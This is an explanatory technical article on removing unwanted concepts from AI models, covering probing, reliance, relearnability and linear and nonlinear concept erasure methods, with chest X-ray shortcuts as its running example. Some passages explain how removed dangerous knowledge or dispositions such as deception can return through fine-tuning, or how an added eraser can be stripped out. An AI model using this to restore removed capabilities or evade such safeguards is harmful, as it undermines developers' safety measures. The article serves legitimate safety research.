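# Removing an unwanted concept from an AI model: changing the training data or erasing the concept from its representations

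## What it means for a model to rely on a concept

Concept removal means changing an AI model so that it stops using, or can no longer reproduce, something its developers do not want in it. This may be a patient's sex in a diagnosis, knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or a tendency to deceive. Researchers call each of these a concept, meaning a property of a model's inputs or behaviour that a person could label. A concept is broader than any single word or pixel. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) give the example of a text about a political figure. If the name is deleted, a classifier trained to recognise political figures will probably still identify the right one from the rest of the text.

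The two main ways to remove a concept from a model are to change the data it learns from and to change the internal representations that encode the concept.

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are long calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training data is the collection of examples used to set those weights. For each batch of examples, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training keeps whatever lowers the error. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if two features reduce the error equally well, training does not favor either, even if a doctor would accept only one of them as a reason.

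Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large, general collection of data, for example by predicting the next word in text from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set, such as X-rays with diagnoses or good answers to users' questions. It normally adjusts what the network learned in pretraining. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight pretrained image models to read chest X-rays. They changed the pretrained weights in steps a thousand times smaller than those of the newly added output layer, to preserve what the models had already learned.

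The calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its representation of the input. One of the models that Li and colleagues compared, RAD-DINO, condenses a whole X-ray into 768 numbers. Later layers build on earlier ones, so a distinction that is faint in early representations can be clear in later ones. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached small classifiers at 17 depths of one X-ray model and trained each to predict a collapsed lung from the representation at that depth. The predictions were about equally unsure for sick and healthy patients through the first 13 blocks of layers, then diverged between the two groups.

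### Decodability, reliance and relearnability

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, which is clearly visible on an X-ray, so collections of X-rays contain many images that show both the condition and its treatment. In the set that Li and colleagues used, a tube was visible in 74 per cent of the images with a pneumothorax and 11 per cent of those without. A classifier trained on such images can do well by detecting the tube.

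Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found signs of this in a widely copied model (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). They measured its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a chest tube but only 0.77 on those without one. Patients without a tube have not been treated yet, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

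Saying that this classifier "picked up on" chest tubes can mean that somebody could detect a tube from the model's representation (decodability), that the diagnosis depends on the tube (reliance), or that the model would quickly relearn this dependence after it was removed (relearnability). Each claim needs its own test because one can be true of a model when another is false.

To test whether a concept is decodable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from a representation. They freeze the model, run thousands of X-rays through it, and store each X-ray's representation *z* at one layer, with a label for whether it shows a tube. They then fit the probe to these pairs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*, adds a constant, and predicts "tube" if the total is above zero. If the probe is accurate on X-rays from new patients, the concept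 is decodable at that layer.

A powerful enough probe can recover anything that is computable from the input, so researchers fit the same probe to randomised labels and compare the results. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point tested. A nonlinear probe, or a linear one at another layer, may still find it.

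Sometimes the only concern is whether a concept can be decoded, regardless of whether the model relies on it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share representations of X-rays instead of the images so that others can train pneumothorax detectors. A recipient who can decode the presence of a chest tube learns that the patient has had an invasive treatment, which the hospital never meant to disclose.

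Reliance is a claim about cause and effect: the model's output changes when the concept changes and all else stays the same. The fitting test is a counterfactual input, a copy of an example that differs only in the concept. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write the effect of a visual cue as a simple difference,

Δ = score(image) − score(image without the cue),

where the score is the model's support for the class it originally predicted. A positive Δ indicates reliance even if the verdict stays the same, because the cue may push the score up without being decisive.

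Making the edited copy is the hard part. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) used an image generator to remove the pneumothorax from X-rays while keeping the tube, and showed that a classifier still detected a pneumothorax. But the generator had learned from images in which the two appear together, so asking it to remove the disease could also remove the tube. To prevent this, *RadEdit* marks one region that must change and another that must not. Its edit shows only that the classifier responds to something other than the disease. Removing the tube while keeping the disease measures reliance on the tube directly.

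Ordinary accuracy is a poor test of whether a model relies on a concept. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, tubes predict disease in both, and a model that looks only for tubes scores well. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to use counterfactual images, which expose the problem without an unbiased test set. The gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured is better evidence than overall accuracy, but it is still indirect because treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways.

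A probe can decode a concept from a model's representations even if the model does not rely on that concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did hardly better on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word representations the models started with, and it remained after training.

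High probe accuracy does not prove that a model relies on a concept, and low accuracy does not rule it out. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found examples of both in a network they had trained to count shapes in an image. In its last layers, probes could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the patches that contained shapes, yet replacing those patches' representations with ones from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two.

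Relearnability is how easily the altered model regains the old behaviour. It is measured by fine-tuning the model on examples that reward that behaviour and counting how many steps or examples it takes to return. The count means little without the same count for a model that never learned the concept, because almost any network can eventually learn to spot a chest tube.

A network with two weights shows that a concept can remain relearnable when it is no longer decodable and the network no longer relies on it. Let *c* be 1 if the X-ray shows a tube and −1 if it does not. An early weight *a* multiplies *c* to give the representation, *ac*, and a late weight *w* multiplies the representation to give the output, *wac*. Both weights start at 1. Setting *a* to zero makes the representation zero for every image, so no probe can detect the tube from it, and the output no longer depends on the tube.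 Suppose a hospital then fine-tunes the network on images in which the tube predicts the label, so that the target output is *c* and the error is ½(*c* − *wac*)². Each training step changes *a* in proportion to *w*, which is still 1, so *a* starts to grow immediately. In the limit of small steps, the output regains half its old dependence on the tube after about 0.6 units of training time (the number of steps multiplied by their size).

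A network that never learned about tubes, with *a* at zero and *w* at 0.01, gives the same result as the edited network on every probe of its representation and every counterfactual image. Under the same fine-tuning, though, it needs about 5.3 units to get as far as the edited network, roughly nine times as long. The edited network gets there faster because of its leftover downstream weight, which neither test measures.

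Real networks behave in related ways. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds while penalising its use of the background, and periodically recomputed where the representation encoded the background. After each update, the trace of the background and its influence on the answer dropped sharply. If the next update was delayed, both could grow again because the background still predicted the labels. This regrowth occurred during continued training rather than after a finished removal, but in both cases a concept can return because it still helps predict the labels.

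### Shortcuts, dangerous knowledge and dispositions

The kind of concept determines which of these properties must be removed. The chest tube is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). Under the causal definition, a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal and so becomes unreliable when the process that generates the data changes. A chest tube does not cause a collapsed lung, and it is no longer a useful clue in an emergency room where nobody has been treated yet.

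Removing a shortcut means ending the model's reliance on a concept, though the model may still represent it. In Fel and colleagues' example, a model that screens résumés may represent the applicant's gender as long as it would give the same score to an otherwise identical applicant of another gender. A hospital might even want its X-ray model to keep detecting tubes for some other purpose. The representation often already contains the information that should drive the diagnosis. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a classifier that relied so heavily on the tube that its AUC fell to 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images that showed a tube or disease but not both. Adjusting only its final scores, separately for patients with and without tubes, raised the AUC to 0.73, so the representation must already have contained signs of disease.

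With dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, the harm comes from the model's correct answers rather than from wrong labels. Removing this knowledge means that the model cannot supply it, however a user phrases the request, and that nobody can easily restore it. Whether the model can relearn what was removed therefore matters far more than it does for a shortcut. A probe is of limited help, because a model may recognise that a passage is about virology without being able to answer a hard question on it. The model should even keep some ability to recognise the subject, so that it can decline to discuss it.

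Testers cannot safely publish real weapons questions with answers, so they usually use WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, as a harmless proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge should score about 25 per cent. A fall to that level after an intervention shows that the model no longer picks the right answers in this format, but the facts may still be in its weights. A model that has merely learned to answer such questions badly would score the same. Repeating the test after fine-tuning helps to tell these cases apart, provided the fine-tuning data does not itself teach the answers. Answering biology questions well is also quite different from being able to guide a person through laboratory work, and a model could lose one ability without losing the other.

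A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, as distinct from knowledge of particular facts. Deceptiveness is one, and so is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Fel and colleagues measure sycophancy by asking a model a factual multiple-choice question, telling it that its answer is wrong, and counting how often it changes the answer. Removing a disposition means removing the behaviour, including in situations nobody tested. The model must still keep the concept, because without a concept of deception it could hardly detect a fraudulent email. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish relying on a concept from expressing it. To refuse a harmful request, for example, a model must rely on recognising the harm without producing anything harmful itself. A finite set of test conversations cannot fully establish that the behaviour is gone, so a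 disposition is the hardest of these targets to declare removed.

### Before, during and after training

Developers can intervene at several stages of building a model. Before training, they can filter out documents on a dangerous subject, or rebalance a set of X-rays so that chest tubes are as common among healthy lungs as among collapsed ones. They can also use counterfactual augmentation, which adds edited copies of examples with either the concept or the label changed. If this works, the model never learns the concept, or never learns to rely on it. But developers have to know in advance what to look for, and correcting an oversight in the pretraining data can require repeating pretraining.

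During training, they can leave the data alone and constrain the representations. Fel and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

*L* = *R* + λω.

*R* is the ordinary error on the task, ω measures how far the model violates a rule, and λ sets how heavily violations count. For the rule "do not rely on the tube", the difference between the average representations of X-rays with and without tubes, with the two groups balanced for disease, serves as the direction that encodes the tube. In the simplest version, ω is the squared rate at which the diagnosis score changes as the representation moves along that direction. Training can reduce ω to zero even when the tube can still be decoded perfectly from the representation.

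After training, developers can work only on the finished model. Concept erasure transforms the model's representations so that a probe can no longer predict the concept from them. LEACE, a common choice, does this for linear probes with a single formula. Unlearning trains the model further to remove knowledge or behaviour, typically using forget data, which the model should lose, and retain data, which it should still handle well. Both methods need little compute compared with pretraining and work on models that somebody else has built. They also start from weights that already encode the concept, like those of the two-weight network whose late weight stayed at 1.

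Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can continue training it. A company may also fine-tune its own model again for new tasks without considering what an earlier team removed. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning it can withstand before the removed knowledge or behaviour returns.

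## Erasing a concept from a model's representations

An eraser is a function that removes a concept from a model's representations. Researchers fit it, like a probe, to data that pairs each example's stored representation *x* with the example's value of the concept *Z*, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. The eraser should prevent probes from predicting *Z* while changing the representations as little as possible. The second requirement makes the task hard, since replacing every representation with zeros would erase any concept.

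### From repeated probes to one projection

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, *w*·*x*, which depends only on the component of the representation *x* along *w*. Subtracting that component from every representation (projecting out *w*) makes the probe useless. But a newly trained probe often still does better than chance because several directions can each encode part of the concept, as Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Null It Out*. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly trains a new probe and projects out its direction until new probes do no better than guessing.

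Each round of INLP removes at least one dimension, along with whatever else that dimension encoded. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) instead looked for a single projection that removes a small, fixed number of dimensions and maximizes the error of the best linear probe. Their method, R-LACE, alternates between training the probe to lower its error and changing the projection to raise it. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which complicates the search. R-LACE therefore searches over all averages of projections, a relaxation that Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) set out in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, and turns the result into a true projection at the end.

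A much simpler way to choose the direction is to take the difference between the mean representations of the two groups. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that projecting out this single direction removed gender information about as well as INLP, which took 35 rounds in the same experiments, and changed the similarities between other words less.

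### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* why the means matter. Under their definition, a set of representations linearly guards a concept if no linear probe, with a score of *b* + *w*·*x*, has a lower expected error than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex measure of error, including cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training.

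The theorem is that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same mean representation. With a convex error, a probe's average error over a group is at least the error it would make by giving every member the group's average score. For a linear probe, this average score is the score of the group's mean representation. If all the groups have the same mean, the probe can therefore do no better than a constant guess. If the means differ, moving the weights slightly away from zero, towards the difference between the means, lowers the cross-entropy below that of the best constant guess.

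Equal means amount to zero covariance between the representation and the concept. Let *Z*ⱼ be 1 for members of group *j* and 0 for everyone else. Then for each coordinate *x*ᵢ,

Cov(*x*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ) = P(group *j*) × (mean of *x*ᵢ in group *j* − overall mean of *x*ᵢ),

which is zero only when the two means agree.

The guarantee covers probes trained to minimise a convex error, but not every threshold set by hand. Suppose a single coordinate takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both groups have a mean of zero, so a linear probe trained this way makes the same guess for every input. But a rule that assigns positive values to the second group and negative values to the first is right two times out of three.

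Many linear maps would equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least on average, measured by the squared distance between old and new:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the mean of all representations, and the matrix *W* whitens them, rescaling and recombining their coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The matrix *Q* keeps only the part of the whitened representation that covaries with the concept, which lies along a single line if there are two groups. *W*⁺ converts this part back to the original coordinates, and LEACE subtracts it.

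Whitening minimises the change made by erasure because, in whitened coordinates, two directions are uncorrelated exactly when they are perpendicular. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the weights change, the mean squared change in the original coordinate is therefore the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Erasing the concept requires setting the weights on the part that covaries with it to zero, and changing any other weight would increase the mean squared change.

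A two-dimensional case shows the difference from an ordinary orthogonal projection. Let *Z* be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂) have mean zero, with

Cov(*x*) = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and Cov(*x*, *Z*) = (1, 0).

The means of the two groups are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). One set of whitened coordinates is *x*₂ itself, which already has variance 1, and

*u* = (*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂)/√1.75,

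which also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with *x*₂. Rearranging gives *x*₁ = √1.75·*u* + 0.5*x*₂. Only *u* covaries with *Z*, so LEACE drops it and maps *x* to (0.5*x*₂, *x*₂). The expected squared change is 1.75.

Orthogonal projection instead sets the first coordinate to zero, giving (0, *x*₂). The mean squared change is 2, the full variance of *x*₁. The groups have equal means under both methods, but the change is 0.25 smaller with LEACE because it keeps the part of *x*₁ that *x*₂ predicts, which has no covariance with the concept.

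INLP does much worse here. A least-squares probe weights the two coordinates in the ratio 1 to −0.5. Projecting out this direction leaves the group means at (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), so a second probe can still distinguish the groups. That probe uses the only remaining direction, so projecting it out too reduces every representation to zeros.

The advantage also holds on real data. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of short biographies produced by BERT, Google's 2018 language model. LEACE reduced linear probes to chance with a small edit. R-LACE nearly achieved this, but INLP did not, and LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. After erasure with LEACE, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from the representations fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between how often it recognised women's and men's professions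 fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was refitted on the erased representations. Representations that have zero covariance with gender overall can still covary with it among people in the same profession, a leak through task labels that He and colleagues analyse.

### What equal means leave behind

A concept can be fully recoverable from representations even when its groups have equal means. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let *Z* be their product. When *Z* = +1, the representation (*x*₁, *x*₂) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When *Z* = −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but multiplying the two coordinates recovers *Z* exactly.

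A small neural network can do this too. For these inputs, |*x*₁ + *x*₂| − |*x*₁ − *x*₂| equals 2*Z*. A network can compute each absolute value with two ReLU units, a common type that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One layer can therefore make a hidden product readable by a linear probe.

The same thing happens in trained models. Fel and colleagues found that, in their image model of waterbirds and landbirds, LEACE can leave information in the covariances between coordinates, which a probe that multiplies coordinates together can recover. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested three concepts in 13 language models: gender in biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy. After LEACE, new nonlinear probes beat always guessing the most common label by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Almost all of this leakage came from gender and safety,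 because linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy in these data.

### Why equalising covariances can backfire

In the coin-flip example, the groups have different covariances because *x*₁ and *x*₂ always agree in one group and always disagree in the other. The next step is to equalise the covariances as well as the means. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the LEACE theorem to quadratic probes, which can also use products of pairs of coordinates. A quadratic probe does no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same means and the same covariances.

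The eraser QLEACE applies a separate map to each group of examples that share a label. Each map subtracts the group's mean, rescales and recombines the coordinates so that their covariance matches a shared target, and adds a shared mean. QLEACE chooses the target that changes the representations least overall. But choosing the right map for an example requires knowing its label, and that choice can leave information about the label in the result.

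Suppose two classes of image are equally common, and a black-and-white pixel is white (1) rather than black (0) in half of the first class and a fifth of the second. Before erasure, the best guess at the class from this pixel is right 65 per cent of the time. The standard deviations in the two classes are 0.5 and 0.4, and QLEACE moves both classes to a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.45. In the first class, 0 becomes −0.1 and 1 becomes 0.8. In the second, they become 0.125 and 1.25. Quadratic probes can no longer predict the class from the pixel, but a lookup table would identify it every time because the four values are all different.

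Quirke and Belrose describe the same effect geometrically. An image's pixel values lie in a box with fixed sides, and each class's map distorts that box into a different slanted shape, which a flexible enough network can learn to recognise.

They tested this by training networks on erased images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured how hard the classes were to learn by the area under the curve of a network's error as its training set grew. For a simple feedforward network, this area rose from 7.14 on the original images to 8.49 after LEACE and 11.41 after QLEACE. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, it rose only slightly after LEACE, from 5.09 to 5.20, but fell to 1.67 after QLEACE, which means that erasing the classes with QLEACE made them far easier for that network to learn.

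QLEACE's failure appeared only after about 16 passes through the training data. Modern networks at first learned more slowly on images altered with QLEACE than on any others, but then their error dropped sharply and ended lower than on the original images. If the test had stopped after ten passes, QLEACE would have seemed the best of the erasers.

LEACE cannot backfire in this way because it applies the same map to every example, and a function of *x* alone cannot contain more information about the concept than *x* does. Quirke and Belrose also built a version of quadratic erasure that applies the same map to every example. It removes the directions in which the groups' covariances differ most, but leaves some of the quadratic information. Although this method begins with LEACE, in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. They suspect that removing those directions also helps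 networks learn, and they advise caution with every known form of quadratic erasure.

### Matching whole distributions

Groups can have the same means and covariances and still differ in other statistics. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to match the groups' entire distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the similarity of two representations with a function that is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If two groups have the same distribution, a pair drawn from different groups is on average as similar as a pair from the same group. LEOPARD trains an orthogonal projection to minimize the difference between these averages. With this similarity function, the difference is zero only if the distributions are identical.

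In the coin-flip example, projecting onto *x*₁ removes all information about *Z*, because the projected value is +1 or −1 with equal chance in each group. LEACE doesn't find this solution because it only removes covariance with the concept, which is zero from the start.

The user of LEOPARD decides how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer erases more of the concept but makes the representations less useful. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the method struggled with strong linear signals, so they applied a version of LEACE first. Before erasure, a nonlinear probe identified gender from BERT's representations of biographies 99.4 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 per cent of the time. With 150 dimensions left, the probe's accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent, but accuracy at predicting professions also fell, from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent. Cutting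 the dimensions to 50 lowered gender accuracy by only another 1.8 points, to 54.1 per cent, but lowered profession accuracy by another 11.4 points, also to 54.1 per cent.

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with KRaM, which Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*. KRaM trains a neural network to push apart examples that have the same concept label, while holding the overall volume of the representations roughly constant so that they neither collapse nor spread out. After KRaM, a probe predicted gender with 56.4 per cent accuracy, and profession accuracy was 51.4 per cent. By a second measure, which also counts how much effort it takes to train a probe to detect the concept, KRaM erased gender more thoroughly than LEOPARD. KRaM was also better at removing race from representations of tweets,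 where accuracy on the main task fell by only two points. LEOPARD can use only an orthogonal projection, so if a concept is spread over many dimensions, LEOPARD has to discard them all.

### Following a nonlinear probe

Other methods extend the idea behind INLP to nonlinear probes. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) introduces IGBP, which trains a neural network as the probe and computes its gradient at each representation. The gradient gives the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. IGBP moves each representation along this direction towards the boundary where the probe assigns equal probability to both values of the concept, then trains a new probe and repeats the process. Unlike in INLP, the direction can differ from one representation to the next.

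Obliviator (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*) trains an encoder in several rounds to reduce the statistical dependence between its output and the concept. With too few passes through the data, the encoder can't carry over the useful information, but too much training before erasure begins can produce representations too complex for the method to constrain well.

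Following a probe's gradient can lead to vectors that the model would never produce, which may damage everything else they encode. Avitan and colleagues start from the idea that natural representations fill only a thin, curved region of the available space, known as a manifold, and that edits should stay within it. Their method, MANCE, works in rounds:

1. It trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and computes the probe's gradient at each representation.
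2. It finds the natural representations nearest to that point and the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in these directions and gives more weight to those with more variation.
3. It removes some of the representation's component along the resulting direction. The step can be at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then projects out the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most, using the same map for every example.

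Avitan and colleagues judged each eraser by how much more accurately a new probe could predict the erased concept than the majority guess, which always picks the most common label. Erasing a concept is easy if other information can be destroyed with it, so they limited the damage to a second property, such as profession when the target was gender. The table gives results for the 39 combinations of language model and concept when accuracy in predicting the second property could fall by at most three percentage points. A combination counts as at chance if the probe's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the majority guess.

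| Eraser | Average leakage (points) | Combinations within the limit | Combinations at chance | Time on one example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 | 4 seconds |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 | 287 seconds |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 | 4 | 20–24 seconds |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 | 20–24 seconds |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 | 475 seconds |

Much of the gain comes from restricting steps to natural directions. When Avitan and colleagues instead allowed steps of a similar average size in any direction, leakage rose from 0.0 to 9.8 points, and only 30 combinations stayed within the limit.

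The comparison with Obliviator is less reliable than the others. The table's averages for Obliviator cover all 39 combinations, but in another comparison in the same paper, only 13 are within the limit, and none of those has any leakage. In both comparisons, Obliviator fully erased the concept in 13 combinations.

The scores also depend on the probe used to measure them. It had a single hidden layer of 128 units, trained for at most 200 steps, and was smaller than the probe inside MANCE itself. A larger probe might recover more of the concept. Avitan and colleagues say that their figures are measurements under one protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is gone. The limit on damage protects only labeled properties.

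Erasing a target concept is harder when it is correlated with something worth keeping. In photographs of faces, for instance, the label "male" has a correlation of about −0.8 with wearing lipstick. With damage limited to one point, MANCE++ could process 39 of 40 facial attributes when the properties to preserve were those least correlated with the target, but only 19 when they were the most correlated.

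### The limits of perfect erasure

How much of a representation could an ideal eraser keep? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound in terms of information, measured in bits. Write *X* for the original representation and *E* for the erased one. If *E* contains no information about the concept *Z*, then

I(*E*; *X*) ≤ H(*X* | *Z*).

The left side is the information that *E* retains about *X*, and the right side is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known. The inequality holds because the information in *E* about *X* has two parts. The first is information about the concept, which is zero. The second is information about differences between examples with the same concept value, and it cannot exceed the total amount of such differences, which is the right side.

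In the coin-flip example, *X* holds two bits and *Z* accounts for one of them, so a perfect eraser can keep at most one bit. Keeping *x*₁ and discarding *x*₂ reaches this limit. Any eraser that keeps more than H(*X* | *Z*) bits reveals at least one bit about the concept for every extra bit it keeps.

An eraser can reach the limit if every group has the same number of possible representations, with the same set of probabilities. It can then pair representations across groups and send each pair to a single output. In the coin-flip example, it could pair (1, 1) with (1, −1) and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1). If the probabilities do not match, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has to merge or randomise some representations and so loses more than the limit requires. Finding the best way to do this is computationally intractable in general, though good approximations exist.

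A concept with two values contains at most one bit, so these limits can look favorable next to the losses measured for LEOPARD and KRaM. But the bound measures only how many bits are lost, and those may be the bits a hospital or employer needs. The theory also assumes a finite set of possible representations, none shared between groups, with known probabilities for all of them. With real data, one has to estimate those probabilities from a sample in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

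*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) turns a related idea into a training method. An encoder compresses *x* into an erased representation *E*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *E* and the concept label. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt *x* and statistical dependence between *E* and the label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, *E* doesn't need to contain it. In the coin-flip example, *E* can be *x*₁ alone, because the decoder can compute *x*₂ as *Z* times *x*₁.

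They prove that if the decoder rebuilds *x* perfectly and *E* is independent of the concept, then *E* has lost the concept and nothing else. Ordinary training may not reach this ideal. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. If women and men have different professions, then profession carries information about gender, and no eraser can remove all the information about gender while keeping all the information about profession. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused only small losses. On BERT's representations of biographies, their eraser achieved a better balance between erasing gender and preserving profession than Obliviator, even when Obliviator had access to the profession labels.

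Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless one knows in detail how the data arose, no efficient method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Removing it selectively would then be at least as hard as breaking the encryption.

### Stored vectors and running models

All of these guarantees apply to a fixed collection of vectors. This suits an organisation that computes representations once, erases a concept and shares only the results. LEACE permanently discards information, so a recipient who never had the original vectors cannot reverse it. However, the group means will be exactly equal only in the data used to fit the eraser, and they may differ again in new data from a different population.

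After a concept is erased from a representation at one layer, the model passes that representation through further nonlinear layers. As in the coin-flip example, even one such layer can make a hidden concept linearly readable again. Erasing a concept at a single layer therefore does not guarantee that the concept will not affect the model's output.

Belrose and colleagues responded with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, run the altered representations through to the next layer, fit the next eraser there, and continue through the last layer. Fitting the erasers in sequence matters because erasing a concept at one layer changes the representations at all later ones, so erasers fitted separately on the unaltered model would not work reliably.

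LEACE can make a vector longer. In the two-dimensional example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 1). Editing many layers sometimes lengthened vectors so much that the model's output was no longer a valid number, a problem that a single edit does not create. Where LEACE increased the total variance, Belrose and colleagues blended it with an orthogonal projection until the variance was back at its original level. Any such blend still equalises the group means.

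"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" used scrubbing to test how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. It measured how well each model predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. Scrubbing with LEACE raised this figure from 0.69 to 1.73 for Meta's LLaMA 7B, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it unchanged. An earlier orthogonal method raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting words by their frequency alone. Both methods remove the same linear information, so much of the harm from the orthogonal method must have come from damage to other information. Some of the harm from LEACE may have too. In Pythia 12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, LEACE raised the figure from 0.62 to 3.20, above that model family's word-frequency baseline of 2.66. A model that predicts this badly has lost more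 than information about grammar, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the others.

The nonlinear erasers are harder to run inside a model than LEACE and LEOPARD, which need only a matrix multiplication. Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original representation, in which case the next layer cannot accept it. MANCE keeps the number of dimensions the same, but for each new input it has to search a stored collection of natural representations for neighbours.

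Adding an eraser to a model also leaves the original weights in place, including the later ones that used the concept, so anyone with a copy of the model can remove the eraser. A developer can prevent this by merging a linear eraser into the next layer's weights, but fine-tuning can still change those weights. RMU and circuit breaking, two methods for removing dangerous knowledge, train the model's own weights to produce different activations instead of adding a separate eraser.

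## How correlated features bring an erased concept back

Most patients with a chest tube have had a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis is a proxy for the tube. If a representation can be used to predict the diagnosis, it can also be used to guess fairly well whether the patient has a tube, even after the tube concept has been erased.

He and colleagues distinguish two ways to infer a concept *Z*, such as the tube, from a representation that predicts a task label *W*, such as pneumothorax. Imputation infers *Z* from *W* alone, using the correlation between them. Conditional leakage uses information the representation contains about *Z* among cases with the same *W*, such as which of two pneumothorax patients has a tube.

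Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, compared with 20 per cent of those without a tube. The strength of the association is

β = P(*W* = 1 | *Z* = 1) − P(*W* = 1 | *Z* = 0) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The usual measure of how well the diagnosis alone predicts the tube is the AUROC, or AUC. It is the probability of correctly guessing which of two random patients, one with a tube and one without, has the tube, with ties counted as half right. The guess here is the patient who has a pneumothorax. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, only the patient with the tube has a pneumothorax, so the guess is right. With probability 0.32, both patients or neither have a pneumothorax, which is a tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.8.

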